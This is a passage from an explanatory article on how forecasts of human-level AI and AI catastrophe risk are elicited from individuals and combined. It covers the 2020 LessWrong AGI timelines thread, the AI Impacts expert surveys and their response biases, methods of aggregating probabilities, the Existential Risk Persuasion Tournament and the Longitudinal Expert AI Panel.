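- The person keeps 15% within 10 years and 50% within 20. The spread falls to 0.67, the 10% date moves from 5 years to about 8.5, and the 90% date moves from 80 years to about 47.
- The person keeps 10% within 5 years and 15% within 10. The median then moves from 20 years to about 187, which few people would accept if they had just said 20.

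The person could also keep all four answers and give up the lognormal curve. The answers are consistent, since the probability never falls, but they describe an odd pattern. The probability of arrival rises by 2 percentage points a year for the first five years, 1 point a year for the next five, and 3.5 points a year in the second decade. This makes sense for someone who thinks that today's methods will either succeed very soon or fail, and that success would then require a new idea. Someone without such a reason has probably made a mistake.

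A conflict like this is likely in practice. AI researchers asked about HLMI in the fixed-probability format gave median answers that match the first two in the example, 5 years for 10% and 20 years for 50%. The other half of the sample was asked directly about 10 years, and their median answer was 10%.

### The LessWrong thread of 2020

In 2020 Ought, a research organisation developing a forecasting tool called Elicit, set up the LessWrong thread on AGI dates with two of the forum's users. The organisers thought people would predict better if they could see and compare one another's curves. The instructions in *forecasting thread ai timelines* (2020) told participants to enter an earliest date, a latest date and the probability that AGI would arrive between them, repeating this for as many bins as they liked. Elicit drew a smoothed curve from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100 and assigned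 any remaining probability to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. Each curve had its own link, so others could lay it over theirs. The tool also gave some of the feedback that a Sheffield interviewer would, such as percentiles and the most likely date.

The 14 participants had medians ranging from June 2030 to after 2100. Many based their bins on scenarios for the future. A typical set had one bin for success with existing methods, a second for AGI after some breakthroughs and a third for "after 2100 or never", which might mean a catastrophe or a decision not to build AGI. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* gives typical dates of 2023–2033 for existing methods and 2035–2060 for a new approach.

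The vote-weighted median of June 2047 may be unreliable. Readers may vote for a comment because it is interesting or well argued, and nobody had checked whether popular commenters forecast better. Because participants had answered different questions, the organisers said they were sharing the combined figures mostly out of curiosity.

#### A loosely defined question

Participants in the thread were asked for a "timeline until human-level AGI" and chose their own definitions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, instead forecast when AI would have a transformative effect on the economy. Another participant borrowed detailed criteria from Metaculus. A third counted only agents that can plan and pursue goals, so AGI would never arrive in a world where separate AI services did most useful work.

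Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and their hardware, counted a system as AGI only if it made no silly mistakes. He thought this was physically impossible with ordinary computers, and that the only real chance was with quantum computers around 2035–2037. He wrote that if the definition allowed such mistakes as long as AI solved problems better than people on average, his forecast would be much like Ethan Perez's. Perez, another AI researcher in the thread, gave a 25% chance that existing methods would lead to AGI, most likely around 2029.

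The organisers concluded that the vague question had worked surprisingly well, because it revealed disagreements about the meaning of AGI as well as about dates. One commenter replied that this made the numbers meaningless, since "AGI" could cover anything from a system that replaces most menial jobs to one that does everything a human can at no extra cost. That objection is weaker for individual curves, because readers could look up each author's definition, and they learned something from Dettmers's two answers. It does apply to the combined median of June 2047, which is not a forecast of any one event.

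#### Two changes of mind

Two participants recorded changes of mind in the thread, and the organisers knew of several more outside it. Ben Pace had given a 30% chance to a stable state that rules out AGI before 2100, which another user called wildly optimistic. Pace agreed and posted a new curve with 15% after 2100, to cover either such a state or the collapse of civilisation. He also corrected a mistake in his first curve, which had put some of the probability he meant for after 2100 in 2080–2100.

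Perez raised his probability of no AGI by 2100 from 5% to 15% after comments from the researcher Adam Gleave. He assigned 5% each to nobody finding the right ideas, insufficient computing power, and over-optimistic planning and unknown problems combined.

The curves also prompted readers to ask about implications that the forecasters had not stated. Kokotajlo's median was late 2034, and his curve fell so steeply afterwards that one reader asked how likely AGI would be if it had not arrived by 2040. Kokotajlo read about 30% off his graph and decided that this felt about right. A reader noticed that another curve implied AGI would probably never arrive if it had not arrived by 2080, and suspected that the forecaster had used too few bins.

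#### Blending two curves

Perez's forecast is the clearest example of building a curve from parts. He divided reaching AGI with existing methods into three steps: a language model at human level, the addition of vision, and the ability to act in the world. He gave them chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/4, and assigned this 25% to the years 2024–2037. He gave another 60% to AGI after fundamental breakthroughs, and spread that 60% evenly up to 2100 because he thought such breakthroughs were too unpredictable to date. He placed the remaining 15% after 2100.

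Another participant, datscilly, had started from the rule of thumb that things have a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long as they already have. In 2020 AI research was 64 years old, counting from a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Under this rule, the chance of still having no AGI after *t* more years is 64 / (64 + *t*), which gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192.

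The organisers replaced Perez's even spread with datscilly's curve, rescaled to fit before 2100, and kept the 25% and the 15%. This moved the median from 2046 to 2040, because datscilly's rule puts more probability on the near future than on any later period of the same length. One commenter had already criticised the rule for this, arguing that there was plenty of evidence against AGI in the next few years.

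Perez thought the blend represented his beliefs better than his original curve, but saw that it might count some scenarios twice, since datscilly's rule arguably covers success with existing methods too. He also noticed that Elicit's smoothing had made his original curve slope down towards 2100, when he had wanted it flat. This may have made his median much earlier. With 25% by 2037 and another 60% spread evenly over the 79 years to 2100, the total reaches 50% around 2054, eight years after the median of the curve he posted.

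#### From two curves to a bet

To propose a fair bet, one commenter looked for the earliest date on which Kokotajlo and a user called SDM clearly disagreed, and chose 2030. Kokotajlo's curve gave a 39% chance of AGI before then and SDM's gave 5%. The average is 22%, so the commenter proposed that SDM pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI came before 2030 and that Kokotajlo pay SDM $22 if it did not. Each would then expect to gain the same amount by their own probabilities:

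- Kokotajlo: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17
- SDM: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

SDM accepted, but Kokotajlo objected that the money would be worth little to him if he won, because he would either not be around to collect it or have much less need of it. To him, the bet was a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing. For an earlier bet on the same subject, a sponsor had lent him his possible winnings in advance, to be repaid with interest in 2030 if he lost. He still thought an ordinary long-term loan would have been a better deal. Bets on AGI are therefore a poor test of how sincerely people believe in early dates, since someone may refuse good odds and still believe the forecast.

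The organisers used the same format for a companion thread on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. They extended the range to 2120 and asked participants to write their probability of "never" in the notes, because Elicit would otherwise combine it with the probability of a catastrophe after 2120. The AI thread had no such rule, so a reader who sees 15% "after 2100" has to check the forecaster's comment to learn whether they expected AGI late or not at all.

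## Surveying AI researchers and combining their answers

An interviewer can spend an afternoon getting one person's curve right. The ESPAI takes each researcher about 15 minutes and compensates for the quick answers by collecting a great many of them. Unlike an interviewer, the organisers must persuade a fair cross-section of the field to reply, then combine thousands of conflicting curves into one.

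### Who receives the ESPAI and who answers

AI Impacts does not choose its experts by reputation. For the 2023 wave it wrote to everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. This came to around 20,000 people. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Each researcher receives an advance notice, a personal invitation and then many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
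2. Respondents receive $50, which cost about $100,000 in all.
3. The survey sends each person down a random path. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so the survey can cover many topics and stay short.
4. On some topics, chance also decides which of several wordings a person sees.
5. Afterwards, the team looks up demographic details of people who did not reply and compares them with those who did.

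About a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered a question about human extinction within the next hundred years. The rest were on other random paths and answered one of two very similar questions, but some readers have thought they skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

About 15% of the people invited answered at least one question, and 14% reached the last one. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, by which a mailing of this size would get a response rate of around 10%, so 15% is respectable. But because the other 85% didn't answer, an opinion held by half of the respondents could be held by anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of all the researchers invited. The survey is informative only if the researchers who didn't answer broadly resemble those who did.

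AI Impacts has checked in several ways whether researchers worried about AI were more likely to answer its surveys. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% got to the end, so few left when they reached the questions about risk. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third. In 2022 the team sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, in case the name of a group associated with AI safety attracted worried researchers. All the combinations of logos got initial response rates of 8–9%, but this is weak evidence because the team was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

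A better check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that this was a particular interest of theirs, so at most roughly that share were AI safety specialists. Among people who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so the figure isn't produced by people already committed to worrying about AI. The check can't detect researchers who ignore such surveys because they find the subject silly, since they are in neither group. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Of the 12 who used it, 2 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. A much stronger test, which AI Impacts suggests, would be to pay some people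 far more than $50 and compare their answers with the rest.

Some known imbalances in who replied skew the results towards later dates and lower risk. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Women replied at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the population.

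Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to stall are presumably less likely to make a career of it. Reminders and payments to respondents cannot correct this bias, because it is already present in the list of people invited.

### Four waves and a survey in between

The ESPAI had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The median forecast for HLMI barely moved between the first two waves, then came 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047. (Older publications give 2059 for the 2022 wave, because AI Impacts later improved its code and data cleaning.)

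Researchers probably came to expect HLMI sooner between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in a year that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 sample came from six venues and the earlier ones from NeurIPS and ICML alone, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion. Wording doesn't explain the change either, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. Even the half of the 2023 sample that answered in the fixed-year format, which produces later forecasts, gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years for both halves together in 2022.

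Researchers' beliefs changed less than "13 years" suggests, however. The pooled 2023 curve passes 50% in 2047 and, by Adamczewski's figures, 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 56% by 2060, and the real curve would be somewhat higher because it flattens as it rises. The 2022 forecast for 2060 was 50%, so researchers had raised their probability of HLMI by that year to perhaps 60%. The median date moved a long way because the curve is so flat there. The 10% date, where the curve is steeper, moved only from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

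*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its newest survey wave, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again. This wave had 43% fewer respondents than the 2023 one, so the margin of error on any average is about a third wider.

All of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so the average forecast may move because researchers changed their minds or because people with different views replied. Asking the same people twice separates the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, in the survey whose rewording of HLMI makes it hard to compare with the ESPAI. They questioned 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML, and recontacted people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). To their knowledge, nobody had recontacted respondents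 before to study forecasts of AI progress. Respondents in 2019 were more optimistic than respondents in 2016 about some specific milestones, such as assembling any LEGO set or composing a Top-40 hit.

The drawback of recontacting people is that the sample can only shrink. Only 352 people answered in 2016, and many of them will have changed their address or lost interest by the next round. Those who answer twice may also be unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts could get some of the benefit of recontacting, with little extra work, by reporting separately on the people who happened to answer in both 2023 and 2024.

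### The extinction questions

Every respondent in 2023 received two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The second had three versions, assigned at random.

| What the question covers | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes of HLMI, such as extinction | 5% |
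| AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

The probability in the third row should be no higher than the one in the second. If humanity perishes because it cannot control its AI systems, then AI advances have caused the disaster, so the third event is a special case of the second. Yet it got twice the probability. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism may make the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the difference between a 5% and a 10% answer in surveys like this one means little.

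The medians can also miss changes in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers. Responding to the criticism that unworried people dropped out of the survey, AI Impacts calculated a worst case in which the true medians would be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. This is reassuring about dropouts, but it also means that many people answered exactly 5%, so the median can stay there while opinion around it shifts a good deal. People who had thought little about the subject also had a median of 5%, but their answers could still be distributed differently from everyone else's.

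*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers to the version in the second row. The mean is higher because a minority gave high probabilities. Both 5% and 16% are defensible summaries of how researchers rated the risk.

That paper's own survey put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a public event at Harvard University. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject. They also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges, and saw a question with an added clause. Nobody can tell how much of the tenfold difference comes from self-selection, but the contrast shows why AI Impacts writes to 20,000 people individually with a vague invitation.

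Critics have objected to the question as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the question's framing and reported the view that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, which partly answers the objection about framing. The questionnaire also does not seem to have frightened respondents. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

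A harder objection is that respondents who answer "5%" may not believe the probability is 5%. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that someone whose true guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a good answer to the concern that people are rounding up, but it is less convincing if many respondents have no settled number in mind and take their cue from the answer format.

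Respondents may also be picturing different disasters. AI Impacts included "disempowerment" to cover cases where humanity effectively ends even if some people survive, and some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. A headline about the "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

### Surveys that ask for worries or preferences

Other surveys of AI researchers don't ask for probabilities, and their results can seem to contradict the ESPAI's. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the written answers by hand. Responsible AI UK reported the result under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

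The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because misinformation is already happening. The ESPAI also found that more than half of respondents thought six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, whereas a probability question measures how likely they think something is once somebody has raised it.

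AI Impacts considers its own methods better, and points out that the London survey had a 4% response rate and apparently excluded 20% of completed responses. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but a 4% response rate leaves more room for bias.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A forecaster cannot convert the share holding this policy preference into a probability of catastrophe, since someone may favour a slowdown because they think catastrophe is likely or because they think it is unlikely but terrible. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may have changed since then, but differences in the questions or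 the samples could also explain the new result.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 5%. The simplest combination is the average, 42.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds:

1. Turn each probability into odds. 80% is 4 to 1, or 4. 5% is 1 to 19, or about 0.053.
2. Multiply the odds: 4 × 1/19 = 0.21.
3. Take the square root, or the *n*th root for *n* people: 0.46.
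4. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.46 / 1.46 = 31%.

The answer is lower because 5% is the more extreme forecast. It implies odds of 19 to 1 against the event, while the first forecast implies odds of only 4 to 1 in favour. Differences near 0% or 100% barely change a simple average. In an example from Adamczewski, lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.1% while the other stays at 10% reduces the average only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

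The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each should triple their odds, which raises one forecast from 80% to 92% and the other from 5% to 14%. The geometric mean of the odds also triples, from 0.46 to 1.38, so the group gets the same result whether it combines the forecasts before or after updating. With simple averaging, the group gets 53% if it averages the updated forecasts, but 69% if it updates the original average of 42.5%.

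The simple average is still right if exactly one of the two forecasters understands the subject and each is equally likely to be that one. The probability of the event is then half of 80% plus half of 5%. The geometric mean also relies on extreme forecasts being well founded. If the second forecaster said 5% out of habit and would have said 0.5% on another day, the combined figure would drop from 31% to 12% for no good reason.

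Both rules always give an answer between the two forecasts, but the right combined forecast is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and get 94%. If both people had read the same article instead, the answer would still be 80%. AI researchers who go to the same conferences are probably closer to the second case.

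The geometric mean of odds fails for the ESPAI because many people answer 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, and a 0% together with a 100% makes it undefined. An analyst can replace extreme answers with milder ones (winsorising), but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. If a third person joins the example above and says 0%, replacing that answer with 1% gives a combined 11%, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 6%. Adamczewski tried various limits on the survey data and found that the simple average was roughly equivalent to the geometric mean with forecasts below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers these limits extreme, since people give their 10% and 90% dates in the survey itself.

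### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

An analyst combining whole curves also chooses between averaging the probabilities people give for each year and averaging the dates they give for each probability. In this invented example, Ana expects the milestone soon and Ben does not.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2070 | 2150 |
| Average of the dates | 2034 | 2051 | 2095 |
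| Average of the probabilities | about 2029 | 2040 | about 2130 |

The last row averages Ana's and Ben's probabilities for each year. By 2040 Ana's probability is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is 50%. The average reaches 10% around 2029, when Ana's probability is about 20% and Ben's is still close to zero. It reaches 90% only when Ana's is 100% and Ben's is 80%, which happens around 2130 if Ben's probability rises evenly between his last two dates.

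Averaging probabilities preserves the disagreement, so the combined curve is wide and starts almost as early as Ana's. Averaging dates produces a curve that is narrower than Ben's and later than Ana's throughout. It puts the 10% point at 2034, which would give a planner who cares about early arrival five years less warning than averaging probabilities.

Averaging dates also fails if anyone answers "never". In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean number of years until a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000, and the median was 40.

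Taking the median of the group's probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of their dates, so there is no need to choose between the two methods. For example, anyone who gives the milestone at least a 50% chance by 2060 has a 50% date of 2060 or earlier, so the same people are counted either way when checking whether they make up at least half of the group.

### Giving more weight to better forecasters

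The ESPAI counts every respondent equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, experts give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. For a well-calibrated expert, about 18 out of 20 true answers should fall between the 5% and 95% values, with about 9 on each side of the 50% value. Cooke's method scores experts on how closely they match this pattern and on how narrow their ranges are, multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and can drop anyone whose calibration is too poor.

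The weights can matter more than the averaging formula. If one person says 80%, another says 5%, and the first has nine times the weight of the second, the weighted average is 72.5%. Reversing the weights lowers it to 12.5%.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for advanced AI because they need to draw on the same skill as the real question. An expert who can predict next year's benchmark scores may be no better than others at forecasting AI in 2060. Tests would also take too long for a 15-minute survey. The ESPAI's shorter-range forecasts could serve as test questions as their dates pass. AI Impacts could then give more weight to the respondents who did well on them and see whether their HLMI dates differ from everyone else's.

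### Reanalysing the 2023 survey

Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers from 2023 with new, open-source code, changing the type of curve, the method of combining people's answers, the treatment of HLMI and FAOL, and the display of disagreement.

#### Fitting each person's curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers about a milestone. The gamma is a common choice for waiting times and has two parameters, shape and scale. Two parameters can match two points exactly, but generally not three, so the curve usually only approximates the respondent's answers.

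Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in probability, so an error of 10 percentage points counted the same anywhere on the curve. As a result, one respondent's 90% became 99.98% on the fitted curve. By this measure, that is no worse than turning 50% into 60%, even though it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. When the gamma curve could not match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% point.

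Adamczewski recommends a different measure, log loss. If *p* is the person's answer and *q* is the probability on the fitted curve, the loss at each point is

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

This loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it grows quickly when the curve's probability is close to 0% or 100% and the person's was not. Changing 90% to 99.98% adds more than 25 times as much loss as changing 50% to 60%. In his final analysis, he avoided the problem by using flexible curves that pass through all three points. The mathematics of these curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted results so that others can reproduce the analysis.

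All this made hardly any difference to the pooled forecast. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, and averaging removed most of the effect of the bad ones. The choice of curve would matter much more in a study of individual respondents.

#### Mean or median across people

Grace and colleagues took the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. For every milestone he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median gives a narrower range of dates. In the early years, most respondents give very low probabilities, but a few give high ones, which raises the mean. In the late years, most are nearly certain, but a few doubters lower the mean.

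The raw answers show this before any curve fitting. Researchers' estimates of the chance of FAOL within 50 years had a median of 10% and a mean of about 25%.

The median has a weakness too, because a few people changing their answers can move it a long way when opinion is split into two camps. Adamczewski found such a split for FAOL in 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. Suppose 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%. The median is 2% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises to 51%. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it gives the same result for dates and probabilities.

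#### One headline instead of two

He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into a single forecast of when AI could do all tasks or occupations. If readers are going to remember one number, he would rather it reflected both questions. He notes that of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, 7 reported at least one of the two forecasts, and 6 of those gave only HLMI.

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
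|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

A rough average of the curves in the first two rows, with no other change, gives a 20% chance by about 2037, a 50% chance by some time in the 2060s or 2070s, and an 80% chance only long after 2110. So merging the questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Switching to the median then moves the 20% date about a decade later and the 80% date much earlier.

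Merging is harder to defend than the other changes. One argument for it is that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also differ. But if respondents answered the FAOL question with the date they expect automation to be adopted, the merged forecast mixes two events, and 2073 is not a forecast for either. Publishing all three rows would let readers see how much the forecast depends on the wording.

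#### Showing how much people disagree

Plots in the earlier papers included a shaded band around the pooled curve, a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Casual readers may not realise that the band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how far researchers agree. If the probabilities that people give for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the 95% interval for the mean with 1,714 respondents is only about 1.7 points either side. It would keep shrinking with more respondents even if nobody's opinion changed. Grace and colleagues warn that their band was narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers' views had converged.

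Adamczewski instead shaded the middle half of individual researchers' curves. This band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He tried showing the middle 95% of researchers, but that band covered almost the entire plot. Even for a job as familiar as retail sales, the middle half of answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

Some of this spread arises because respondents saw different question formats and milestones, but people who answered the same question also disagreed widely. 15% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less, and 15% put it at 75% or more. Researchers seem to underestimate this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

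Adamczewski urges people not to reduce the survey to the year with a 50% chance. For those who need one sentence, he suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. Giving two dates shows that the forecast covers a range, but it leaves out the disagreement between researchers, and nobody in the survey answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

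## Running panels and tournaments of forecasters

A survey like the ESPAI can show that AI researchers disagree, but it can't show much about why, because each person gives only a few numbers, once. A panel brings the same people back, so the organisers can see who changes their mind, ask for reasons, show members one another's arguments, and score the forecasts whose dates have passed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, has long argued for adding competition. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms make more accurate probability estimates on which topics.

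### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's team recruited for the XPT in the spring of 2022. In its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team said superforecasters and subject experts would work together on threats from AI, biology, climate and nuclear war, over periods from under three years to more than thirty. The tournament ran from June to October. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI.

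The forecasters went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, and superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that members of each group had to deal with the other group's arguments.
4. Each merged team read the forecasts and reasoning of another merged team, and its members made their final forecasts.

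According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

#### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 are hard to reward with money. Participants would have to wait most of a century for the result, and nobody could collect for correctly predicting human extinction. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the tournament's prize money therefore rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about other participants' answers.

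In reciprocal scoring, two panels of good forecasters work separately, and the organiser pays each member according to how closely they predict the other panel's median answer. Members can't consult the other panel, so their best clue to its answer is the evidence that both panels have. In a randomised experiment, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as forecasts rewarded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). But the experiment used questions whose answers could be checked, so it can't show that the method works for questions about extinction.

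Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding their opinions. Suppose a member believes extinction has a 3% chance but expects the other panel's median to be 0.4%. They would score best by answering 0.4%. If everyone thinks this way, both panels may settle on a figure that few members believe. The XPT's organisers reduced the problem by asking participants both what they believed and what they expected each group to answer. Comparing the two, they found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

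#### A large gap that debate hardly closed

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
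| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, but probabilities this small are unstable. In a post on the tournament's lessons, Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute explain that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, then overestimate it when asked to think about it. They suggest asking whether the event is more or less likely than a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning.

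*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the two groups' views converged very little, although the organisers had expected them to move closer together. On the risk of extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Some participants blamed the format. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been taking part for months and were tired, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the discussions. One participant doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics, and another wondered whether loyalty to the original teams had made people stubborn. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

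A better format might not have been enough, because the two groups often agreed about the near future. If worried and unworried forecasters both give a 70% chance that spending on the largest AI experiment will pass some threshold by 2024, the outcome won't be evidence for either side. If the worried side had instead said 90% and the unworried side 30%, and spending passed the threshold, a neutral observer should triple the odds that the worried side is right, because it had considered that outcome three times as likely. Morris and the institute concluded that at least some of the XPT's short-run questions had failed as early warnings, and that tournaments should reward people for writing good questions as rigorously as for answering them.

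They also proposed stricter debates, in which each side must show that it fully understands an argument before replying, and both agree in advance which near-term results would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the institute held a structured debate between 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The two sides still disagreed widely at the end.

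### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute designed LEAP more for repeated surveys than for debate. It started the panel in June 2025 and plans to question the same people for three years.

| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | 119 | Think tanks and research groups such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
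| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Top records in geopolitical forecasting |
| US public | about 1,400 | Mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, weighted to match the population |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. Computer scientists are 22% of them, well short of the 40% in the institute's rules for recruiting a replacement panel (section 2). This probably matters little, because the four groups made similar forecasts. In the first three rounds ("waves"), 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

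The institute runs a survey wave roughly once a month and completed eight in the first eleven months. Each wave has a theme, such as scientific discovery, robotics or security. For most quantities, members give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates and explain their reasoning. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as the ESPAI takes. Participants of all kinds wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

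Forecasters' explanations can reveal disagreements that don't show in their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a summary of the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions about AI companies and data centres. But some members thought that high valuations and rapid building were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly raise companies' revenues without more staff. These two groups should react differently to a fall in AI share prices, and the institute can check whether they do.

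#### Uncertainty and disagreement

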